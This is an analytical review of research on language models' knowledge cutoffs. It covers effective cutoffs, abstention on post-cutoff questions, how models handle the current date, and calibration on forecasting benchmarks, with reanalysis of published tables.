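In one study, some models were more accurate on claims from after their cutoff. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The models could label each claim true or false or give no verdict. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was right on 66% of claims from before its cutoff and 80% of later ones. GPT-4o rose from 73% to 80% and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 63% to 69%, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed at around 55%.

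It would be surprising if the models knew more about events they hadn't seen, and Saju and colleagues offer other explanations. A claim dated 2024 may be about something that happened in 2020. OpenAI may have trained its models further on later data. The models may also judge claims partly by their wording, since false rumours are often worded in recognisable ways.

The claims up to 2020 come mainly from an existing collection, and the later ones from a different source. Comparing GPT-3.5's results before and after its September 2021 cutoff therefore largely means comparing two collections. If the second contains more plainly false claims, accuracy could rise for that reason alone.

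Refusals may matter here too. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so its overall accuracy of 73% can only refer to the claims it judged. If it declined to judge more of the difficult claims after its cutoff, its accuracy on the rest would go up. Daily Oracle counts refusals as errors, so there they lower accuracy instead. How refusals are counted can decide the result, because some models refuse far more often than others. On questions about events after each model's measured cutoff, *LLMLagBench* reports refusal rates from 13% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

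### Does fame explain the difference?

The results may be mixed because some events are reported much more widely than others. Thousands of articles report the result of an election, so a model trained on them will correctly name the winner, but its accuracy drops a lot when it has to predict the next election. Far fewer texts describe a particular finding about catalysts, so a model may never have learned it even if it was published before the cutoff. In that case, the cutoff makes little difference to accuracy.

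A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the outcomes from before its cutoff, and gets a share g of the others right by reasoning or luck. Its accuracy before the cutoff is m + (1 − m)g. After the cutoff it is just g, so the drop is

drop = m(1 − g)

On CUSP's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 had a g of 0.79 and a drop of 0.038, so m is about 0.18. We can make the same estimate for the Metaculus questions using Brier scores. If a remembered outcome scores 0 and any other question scores 0.24, an average of 0.11 means that the models remembered about 54% of the outcomes. These estimates are rough because they assume that questions are equally hard on both sides of the cutoff and that models are certain of whatever they remember. But we would expect a difference of this size if the models had absorbed much more about major news than about scientific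 papers.

CUSP gives another sign that the models knew little about the results it covers. When asked to guess when results from before its cutoff became public, GPT-5.4 scored 0.28, where 1 means the exact month. It scored 0.72 when it could search web pages from before the cutoff. So the information was online before the cutoff, but the model hadn't retained it.

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the effect of an event's fame, because they compared topics within one study. After they told the models to forget, the gap between earlier and later questions was 0.111 for politics and geopolitics and only 0.010 for business. They suggest that models learn widely covered events more deeply, which makes that knowledge harder to suppress.

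These two figures exaggerate how much the cutoff's effect differs between the subjects, because they are what remained after the instruction to forget had closed 33% of the gap in geopolitics and 91% in business. Without the instruction, the gap must have been about 0.17 in geopolitics (0.111 divided by 0.67) and 0.11 in business (0.010 divided by 0.09). So the models did a good deal worse after the cutoff in both subjects, and the drop was about one and a half times as large in geopolitics, the more famous one. Fame seems to have a large effect on how well a model can follow an instruction to forget, and a more modest effect on how much worse it does on events that really are after its cutoff.

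Fame also can't be the whole explanation because the drop depends on g, how well a model can do without remembering. GPT-5.4 could often tell which of four scientific methods was most plausible, so perfect memory could have added only about 20 points. Memory could have added about 50 points on the yes-or-no questions, yet there was almost no drop. One likely reason is that the papers are obscure. Another is that remembering a paper's main finding doesn't help much when the question depends on an altered detail. For example, GPT-5.4 answered the catalyst question wrong even when it was given the paper.

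A better test would vary fame and keep everything else the same. Daily Oracle may already allow this, because each day it draws three articles from the most covered topics and three at random. If fame matters, accuracy should drop more at the cutoff on questions about the most covered topics.

Such a test should also record confidence. CUSP measured calibration on both sides of the cutoff, but its models already had low accuracy before it. Li and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy but didn't measure calibration error. Neither study directly tests for the combination most likely to mislead a user: high accuracy on a subject before the cutoff, low accuracy after it, and unchanged confidence.

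## Do models know where their knowledge ends?

A model can lower its confidence about recent events only if it can tell that they are recent. To do that, it needs a rough idea of when its knowledge ends, and often of today's date. The developer's stated cutoff is little help, because the model may not have learned that date and its knowledge may end earlier. Researchers therefore estimate an effective cutoff from the model's answers and check whether its behaviour changes around that date.

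### Measuring the effective cutoff

One way to find where a model's knowledge ends is to ask it about many dated events and look for the date after which its answers get worse. For *LLMLagBench*, researchers at the University of Lodz took about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from widely reported stories, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. One of these was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. They dropped questions with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

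The prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one. An algorithm then looks for breaks, which are dates at which the average score shifts abruptly. It adds a break only if that improves the fit by more than a set penalty, so it can find one, several or none.

xAI's Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 points on events up to late 2024 and then got much worse, with breaks in November 2024 and at the start of January 2025. This fits the November 2024 cutoff that xAI gives. The match is poorer for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, whose average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that *LLMLagBench* lists for it.

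Many models have more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 points until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. *LLMLagBench* suggests that such partial cutoffs come from separate stages of training, such as a first stage that ended in early 2023 and a later update with less data. That may be right for some models, but eleven models from nine companies have a break on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a training stage at almost the same time. The cause is more likely something the models share, such as the web pages they learned from or the questions, which may get harder at that point.

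The cutoff dates that developers publish closely match the measured knowledge boundaries of some newer models. *FinCutBench* (2026), which uses financial facts, puts the boundary of Claude Haiku 4.5 at February 2025, the month Anthropic gives as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. Anthropic gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. For Google's Gemini, the measured boundary and the stated cutoff are both March 2026. Other developers publish less. According to *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, DeepSeek says only that it collected some of the data for its V4-Flash model no later than about May 2025. The study also cites an outside estimate of July 2025 for the model's effective cutoff.

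### Asking a model for its cutoff

When asked for their training cutoff, models tend to give a date that is too early. *LLMLagBench* lists both the developer's stated cutoff and the model's own answer for 23 models. Seventeen gave an earlier date than the developer, and the other six gave the same date. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, almost three years too early. That was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, so the newer model may have learned the date from text that older chatbots wrote.

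Even a right answer may not come from the model's own knowledge. Four of the six matches are Llama models from Meta. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested two Llama 3 models in *The Date You Didn't Set*. The standard template for both prints a December 2023 cutoff at the top of the conversation, where the model can read it.

A model's stated cutoff can also change while its name stays the same. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 for its cutoff every day for a month. Its answer was January 2026 on 23 days, the end of August 2026 on six days, and both on one day. On the six days when it answered August, it also wrote longer comments and rated proposed reforms lower. The researchers think the service was running a different model or configuration under the same name. If so, even a week-old measurement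 of the effective cutoff could have been out of date.

### Abstention after the cutoff

A model doesn't need to know its exact cutoff date if it can recognise that it has no answer. *LLMLagBench* invited every model to say "I don't know", but some did so far more often than others. After the last break in their scores, the share of questions they declined ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-OSS-120B at 32%, Grok 4 at 77% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 95%.

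Missing knowledge can't explain this range, since all of these models knew little about the events. Most of the variation probably comes from post-training, where developers can reward a model for admitting ignorance or for attempting an answer. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, attempted only 15 questions about 2025 and got them all wrong. A version of the same model with further training seems to have answered much more freely, and it got full marks on 20 of 252 questions from after the cutoff. Size may matter too. Gemma 3 27B declined 46% of the later questions, over three times as many as the smaller Gemma model.

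A high abstention rate is useful only if the model abstains less on questions it can answer. Grok 4 abstained on 6.5% of questions about events before its cutoff and 77% after it, so an abstention gives a user some evidence that the question is about a later event. Mistral's small Ministral 8B declined 92% of questions after its break, but it declined 80% of all questions, so its abstentions give little evidence of whether a question falls after the break.

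*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models, including some from 2026, on 3,000 questions the models should mostly be unable to answer. A quarter were about events after the cutoff. The rest were about invented people and places, very obscure facts, or a value the researchers had removed from a document. Across all four types, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged 86% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 28%. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic classifier missed many hedged answers. In a sample that people checked, its rates were 14 points too low on average.

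Şenol and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence in a separate message. Models that held back more weren't clearly better calibrated when they did answer. On the questions it answered, Haiku 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42, slightly worse than GPT-5.4-mini's 0.37. Claude Sonnet 5, which held back 74% of the time, had an ECE of 0.14. Across the 14 models, the correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.67, so there could be a moderate link or none.

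Models that did well on questions about events after the cutoff also did well on questions about invented names (correlation 0.95). This suggests that they detect unfamiliarity rather than recency. A model can decline a question about a company founded last month because the name is unfamiliar, just as it would for a company that never existed. Detecting unfamiliarity won't help when a known fact has changed, such as who governs a state, because nothing in the question is unfamiliar.

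### Claims to know and actual knowledge

*LLMLagBench* can't fully distinguish missing knowledge from refusal to answer, because it scores "I don't know" as zero. Google states a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model gave July 2024 when asked, and its scores had collapsed by the end of June 2024. The model may have no knowledge of the second half of 2024, or post-training may have taught it to decline questions about events after what it treats as its cutoff.

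Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by making models choose a value even when they say they don't know it. Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. These are monthly figures such as inflation and the oil price, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

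The first version of each question asks only for the value. For US inflation in June 2023, the options are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. In the second version, each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. The third version asks the model to predict the value, again with a choice between already knowing the outcome and not knowing it. The fourth adds an instruction to assume today is the last day of the previous month.

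Some of these facts are easy to guess. Monthly figures often barely change, so a model that knows May's value can get June's right. The Federal Reserve also usually leaves its rate unchanged. To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues dropped the 47% of numerical facts for which repeating the previous value would give the right answer. For rate decisions, they gave rises, cuts and no change equal weight. This left 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing is right about 27% of the time.

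GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because the second covers all 2,226 facts. From the paper's breakdown of the controlled facts, GPT-5's claims there come to about 45%. Accuracy also includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and gets 27% of the others right, then

accuracy = k + 0.27(1 − k)

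For GPT-5 this gives a k of 0.67. The table makes the same two adjustments for the other three large models.

| Model | Right | Known (estimate) | Claimed as known | Right when claimed | Right when not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

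Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the leading models know more facts than they claim to. After these adjustments, that is clearly true only of GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claimed to know about as many facts as they did, while Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know more than twice as many as it did. Two small Qwen models from Alibaba did even worse, claiming to know about 70% of all the facts with an accuracy of 36% to 37%.

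Even if a model claims to know a suitable number of facts, those claims are no use if they are about the wrong facts. GPT-4o's claims were informative, since it was right 83% of the time when it claimed to know and 34% when it didn't. DeepSeek-V3.2 made slightly more claims, but they were much less useful for judging which answers to trust.

GPT-5 understated its knowledge partly because it set a high threshold for saying it knew a value. When it claimed to know one, it was nearly always right, and a person who is 70% sure of a share price might well say they don't know it. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 picked the right answer 59% of the time but claimed to know it 5% of the time. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51. Recognising a number in a list is also easier than recalling it, so the test may overstate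 what GPT-5 could have produced unprompted.

### When the claims stop

Qian and colleagues also compared when each model's knowledge ends with when it stops claiming to know. They defined the end of knowledge as the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between guessing and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. The claims end in the last quarter in which the model claims knowledge at least half as often as it did for those years.

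For GPT-5, both dates are the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. It disclaimed nearly every controlled fact after that point. GPT-4o disclaimed 97% of the facts after its own boundary, and DeepSeek-V3.2 disclaimed 96%. So these models can identify fairly well where their knowledge ends, at least when the question includes a date and offers a way to disclaim knowledge. GPT-5 did worse on older facts, disclaiming 46% of them even though it answered three-quarters of those disclaimed correctly.

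Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest case of a model claiming knowledge of periods it can't answer about accurately. Its accuracy fell to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Even after that point, it disclaimed knowledge of only 78% of the facts. On general news, *LLMLagBench* found breaks for the same model in February and September 2023. The model seems to have learned the news of 2022 but few of that year's monthly figures, and its claims may reflect its knowledge of the news. A single effective cutoff for the whole model would hide this difference.

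The size of these gaps depends partly on the thresholds. With a lower threshold, Llama's gap stays at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grows from one quarter to six.

Telling a model to assume a past date changed how often it claimed prior knowledge much more than it changed its answers. GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge in 39% of its ordinary predictions and 1% of its dated ones, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o's claims fell from 33% to 4% and Llama's from 63% to 0%, also with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%. Disclaiming prior knowledge is arguably correct here, because the model is told to answer as it would have on that date. But the disclaimer doesn't make the answer a real forecast, for the same reason that instructions to forget fail.

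### A signal inside the model

It is harder to tell whether a fact has changed than whether an event is recent, and models' confidence hardly reflects such changes. Their activations may still contain some of the relevant information. Elbadry and colleagues recorded the activations of six small open models as the models answered questions about who held a post in years after the cutoff, then trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether the holder had changed. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 on facts it hadn't seen.

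The weights can't contain the outcome of an election that came after the training text, so the classifier presumably picks up how likely a fact is to change, for instance that football clubs often replace their coaches. But it also picks up more than that, since in a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of the facts, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, while a baseline built on how often such posts change hands found 49%. Ranking the facts by the model's uncertainty about its first token found 45%.

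### Two versions of the current year

A model needs the current year to estimate how much might have changed since its cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found that models encode the year in two forms, which can be inconsistent with each other.

The first is implicit in the model's choice of verb tense. A model will continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", but for a year far in the future it will prefer "will" or "is". The researchers tried each year in turn and recorded the first one for which past tense was less likely than present or future. In 13 models without post-training, that year was on average within ten months of the training cutoff.

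The second is the year the model gives when asked, which comes from post-training. Before post-training, a small version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave different years for different wordings of the question. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it always gave 2023. When the researchers added 200 to the years in those conversations, the model gave 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

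A date in the prompt similarly affects the year a model states far more than the verb tenses it uses. The researchers fine-tuned the small OLMo 2 model to take the current year from a line in the prompt, then tested it on all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% of cases.

This is probably because the model's choice of tense and the year it states rely on different processes. The researchers could change the tense in a larger OLMo 2 model by replacing its internal representation of the year in the sentence with that of another year. The model seems to have learned a link between each year and a tense, much as it learns which capital belongs to which country, and a line elsewhere in the prompt doesn't change a link learned from thousands of examples. The researchers found no consistent process of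 this kind for the stated year, which the model can take from the prompt. When they edited the weights to change the links, the year implied by the tenses moved to within six years of the target in all eight tests, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

The 1.7% figure overstates the problem in ordinary use, because most of the target years were absurd. It represents six successes, all of which must be among the twelve targets from 2019 to 2030, because the year implied by the tenses never left that range. A model that reads a date one or two years past its cutoff may therefore do much better. Results for other models also vary widely. Qwen3.5 27B and 9B both stated the right year every time, but their tenses matched it for 53% and 1% of the targets, respectively.

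The study measured tenses, not confidence, but it gives a reason to doubt that a model that correctly states the year has also adjusted everything that depends on the year.

### The date in the system prompt

Many chat systems now put today's date in the system prompt, the hidden text that comes before a user's first message. Zahran and colleagues measured how the date affects models' answers to questions that don't depend on it. They ran six open models on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, changing only the date.

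Changing the date in the input from one day to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of the answers between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the overall score typically moved by only about 2 points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of the answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once. So most of the switching probably comes from sensitivity to any small change in the input rather than from reasoning about time.

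Dates far from the present lowered scores more, but only for the two Llama models. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that lowered scores most and found one in the year 3846 that reduced Llama 3.1 8B's general knowledge score by 36.5 points. The models often refused to answer and questioned the date, in one case citing the December 2023 cutoff and the year 3846. The printed cutoff contributed to the losses. For Llama 3.2 3B, the worst dates were in 1941 and 1963, and most of the loss disappeared when the researchers moved the printed cutoff to before those years.

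Changing the printed cutoff to the year 3000 also removed 40% to 61% of the loss, even though 1941 and 1963 still come before that cutoff. We therefore can't conclude that the models were carefully comparing the two dates. When the researchers kept the day at 14 July and tried other years, no year lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on general knowledge or mathematics by more than 5.2 points, so the loss came from particular combinations of day, month and year.

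### Models that dispute the date

Some models have rejected the current date even when a user insisted on it. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. When Karpathy told it the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It accepted the date and apologised once it could look up current information.

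An earlier Google model had made the same mistake. A user's post on the company's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, quotes the model's reasoning, which attributed the 2025 dates in some files to a wrong system clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised for the error and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

Gemini 3 was overconfident about the date itself when it assumed the year was 2024. It was released more than ten months after its pretraining data ended, so the year was never 2024 when the public used it. For most models, the year suggested by their training data is likewise wrong for much of the time they are in use. A model that had learned how long models take to be released and how long they stay in use would have given 2025 or 2026 a much higher probability than 2024, even without a search.

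Search doesn't always remove the doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro when it had both the date and current search results. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model reasoned that news items from 2026 suggested "alternate reality or satire", but it still named the right person. For other questions, it supposed that someone was testing it or wanted fiction. The user says it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it spent a lot of effort doing so.

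These examples come from one user and don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can state something correctly in its answer while treating it as fiction in its reasoning. The answer alone may therefore not show how much weight the model gave to the news. That would matter more for breaking news, when there are fewer reports to counter the model's doubt.

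## How well calibrated are models when they forecast without outside help?

Forecasting questions test a model's confidence when it can't have learned the answer and has to judge how far its general knowledge applies. In the main tests below, the model sees only the question, with no search results, news articles or market prices. Calibration has improved since 2022, and some of the worst published figures for recent models seem to come from misreading the numbers the models gave.

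### Early tests

In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from three forecasting competitions. One question was whether a Tesla would demonstrate fully autonomous driving before the end of 2021. They trained models on questions that closed before 11 May 2021 and tested them on later ones. The best model, built on Google's T5, got 65% of the true-or-false questions right, compared with 92% for the combined forecast of the human competitors. The human figure uses the last forecast before each question closed, when much of the relevant news was already out.

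Zou and colleagues also measured calibration on the test's 951 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. The calibration error was 40% for the T5 model, 8% for the human crowd, and 17% for another model that read the news day by day and learned from the crowd's daily forecasts as well as from the outcomes. The crowd's forecasts probably helped because a forecast of 70%, unlike a yes-or-no outcome, shows how confident a forecaster should have been. Both models could read news articles from before each question closed, so neither was forecasting entirely without help.

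In *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), the blogger dynomight gave GPT-4 only the text of 5,000 questions from Manifold, a site where anyone can post a question for others to bet on. GPT-4's forecasts were too extreme in both directions. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35% to 40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60% to 75% of the time. Some questions were impossible to predict from their text, such as whether the person asking would reach a New York airport by 2pm, though GPT-4 sensibly gave that one 50%.

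In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested small open models, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, on questions from Metaculus. Each model answered between 145 and 401 yes-or-no questions. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 67% and didn't clearly fall as the questions got further from a model's cutoff.

The calibration results are hard to interpret. The paper calls them Brier scores, but its formula compares a model's confidence with a transformed version of the crowd's final forecast instead of with the outcome:

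crowd confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P)

P is the probability the crowd gave to what actually happened. Even if the crowd was certain and right, the formula gives only 0.73, so a model that was also certain and right would lose marks.

The published scores (0.32 to 0.82) don't seem to follow this formula either. A score of 0.82 would require the crowd to have leaned the wrong way on about 60% of the questions just before they resolved, which is hard to believe. Several of the scores look more like ordinary Brier scores for models that are nearly always certain, since a model that is always 100% confident gets a Brier score of one minus its accuracy. GPT-2 had an accuracy of 0.58 and a score of 0.42, and OLMo 7B had an accuracy of 0.21 and a score of 0.82. If so, these small models were about as overconfident as a model can be.

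### Three thousand questions from Polymarket

Li, Li and Cong (2026) ran the largest recent test in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* They gave six models only the text of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market with more than 600,000 resolved questions. About half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and half from 30 June 2025 onwards.

| Forecaster | Brier score, to end of 2024 | Brier score, from mid-2025 |
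|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Base rate for every question | 0.233 | 0.216 |

The last row shows the score from giving every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved yes. On the later questions, the Claude models beat this score by only 0.024 to 0.033. The larger Qwen model roughly matched it, and the smaller Qwen model did worse. Newer versions of Claude were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

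The paper treats the later questions as coming after every Claude model's cutoff. By the cutoffs it lists, this is nearly true for three of the models but not for Sonnet 4.6. The paper gives that model's cutoff as January 2026, and about 42% of the later questions Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved by then.

For Opus, the paper also splits the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The earlier questions come first and the later ones second:

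0.023 − 0.048 + 0.233 = 0.208

0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193

Reliability, the part of the score that measures calibration, improved after the cutoff. The typical gap between probability and result, which is the square root of reliability, fell from about 15 points to about 11. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance, but there is no sign that calibration got worse. Resolution fell, meaning Opus became less able to tell which events would happen. A drop in resolution without a clear loss of calibration is roughly what we would want from a model that has less information. Perfect calibration would have lowered Opus's post-cutoff score only from 0.193 to 0.181, so most of the error comes from not knowing the outcomes.

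The Claude models here scored surprisingly poorly on questions from before their cutoffs, at about twice the 0.11 that the models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* averaged on pre-cutoff Metaculus questions. This is probably because a random sample of Polymarket contains many obscure questions whose outcomes the Claude models never learned.

Li, Li and Cong sorted the questions by trading volume to look for an effect of fame. All four Claude models did slightly better on the most traded third than on the least traded third before the cutoff, and slightly worse after it. The change ranged from 0.019 to 0.045. This pattern fits the idea that models remember famous outcomes, but each third has only about 500 questions per period, so chance alone could easily shift one model's figure by 0.02. The four models also answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

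### KalshiBench and its tables

Nel reports much more alarming figures from KalshiBench, a benchmark of 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident, that only Claude beats the base rate, and that longer reasoning harms calibration. Nel bases the last conclusion on GPT-5.2, which ran at its highest reasoning setting and had the worst ECE.

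These conclusions depend on what the models' numbers meant. GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of yes. Nel's counts of each model's answers make this fairly clear. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50. If its numbers were probabilities of yes, it answered "no" at least 230 times to questions where it put the probability of yes at 50% or higher.

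The other models seem to have made the same mistake to different degrees. In the table, the last column is average confidence minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 9.4 points |
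| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 16.0 points |

Only Claude clearly followed the prompt, so only its reported expected calibration error (ECE) is likely to be about right. If a model is 90% confident that the answer is "no" but gives the probability of "yes" as 90 instead of 10, it gets a large error whenever it is correct.

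A second table in the paper supports this reading. It groups the answers by the number the model gave and lists an "accuracy" for each group, including 34% for the 104 questions on which GPT-5.2 gave 90 or more. If we multiply each of GPT-5.2's accuracies by the size of its group and add the results, we get 121, which is the number of questions that resolved yes. GPT-5.2 answered 196 questions correctly. So the column shows how often the answer was yes, whatever the model had answered. Elsewhere, Nel gives GPT-5.2's error rate above 90% confidence as 28%, which means it was right about 72% of the time.

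Average confidence minus accuracy is a sounder measure because it hardly depends on which way a model read the prompt. When the paper averages confidence, it counts a number below 50 as confidence in "no", so 20 and 80 both count as 80%. The grouped data reproduce Claude's 73.8% only with this method. On this measure, overconfidence ranges from 4.5 to 16 points, and Qwen3 is the most overconfident model instead of GPT-5.2.

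The measure can miss miscalibration because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. For GPT-5.2, we can partly check this using the error rates Nel gives for answers above 70%, 80% and 90% confidence. A rough reconstruction gives an ECE of about 0.15 and a Brier score of about 0.25, while the paper reports 0.395 and 0.433. Always giving the base rate would yield a Brier score of 0.24, so GPT-5.2 was probably about as good as the base rate, not far worse as the reported score suggests.

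All this is inferred from the published tables, and reading the individual responses would settle it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives some independent support. On a proof task, GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, so GPT-5.2 is at least not badly calibrated in general.

Nel's main finding holds in a weaker form. Answers with more than 90% confidence should be wrong less than 10% of the time, but the error rate was 15% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 21% for Claude and 28% to 32% for the other three models.

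### Other tasks and other information

Several newer results on calibration in tasks other than forecasting vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions with known answers and measured a smoothed version of ECE. This error was 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini had the highest accuracy.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of a set of open mathematical conjectures, then let it try. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have been had the model always forecast 50%. Still, it solved 5% of the problems it gave a 50% to 59% chance, and three of the eight it gave an 80% to 89% chance. The AUROC was 0.71, so a user could have ignored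 the probabilities themselves and used their ranking to decide which problems to try first.

Judging its own success may be especially hard for a model because its training text describes the work of people and older models. These results at least show that a model that is well calibrated on exam-style questions may not be well calibrated on forecasts.

Outside information also affects the results. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models news reports and current market prices for 1,367 events on Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sport. Five models they highlight had ECEs from 0.041 to 0.067, while the market prices scored 0.069. A model can get much of that calibration by staying close to the market price. In a smaller test of 100 events, forecasts were worst when models had neither news nor prices.

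### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

KalshiBench can't show whether longer reasoning makes models more overconfident, because it compares models from different companies that differ in many other ways. The pattern linking token use to overconfidence is also weaker with the corrected measure. GPT-5.2 used more than three times as many tokens as Qwen3 but was slightly less overconfident. The two models that used the fewest tokens, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the least overconfident, but five models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

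Comparisons between closely related models give better evidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions built on the same base models. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model got 72% right with an ECE of 0.129, and a reasoning version got 73% right with an ECE of 0.042. Accuracy barely changed, so the improvement in calibration must have come from more suitable confidence. The ordinary version stated 85% or 95% confidence on more than 80% of the questions, while the reasoning version used a wider range.

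Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to models considering alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. When they removed such passages from the reasoning, calibration got worse. Qwen3 should have provided the cleanest comparison, because its reasoning can be switched off without changing its weights. However, the figures for Qwen3 with reasoning match those for another model, QwQ, in every column, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

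Training a model to reason may help even if making it reason for longer does not. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on obscure factual questions. The model attempted more answers and made more things up. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly sure of 2005 without any new evidence. When its final answer was wrong, that answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort, so much of the extra reasoning came after the model had already reached the wrong answer.

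Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also found that more reasoning made calibration worse. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of statements from climate reports and asked how confident the reports' scientists were in each. The model overestimated the scientists' confidence more when it had a larger reasoning budget. Because the task was to judge other people's confidence, the result may be weak evidence about the model's confidence in its own answers.

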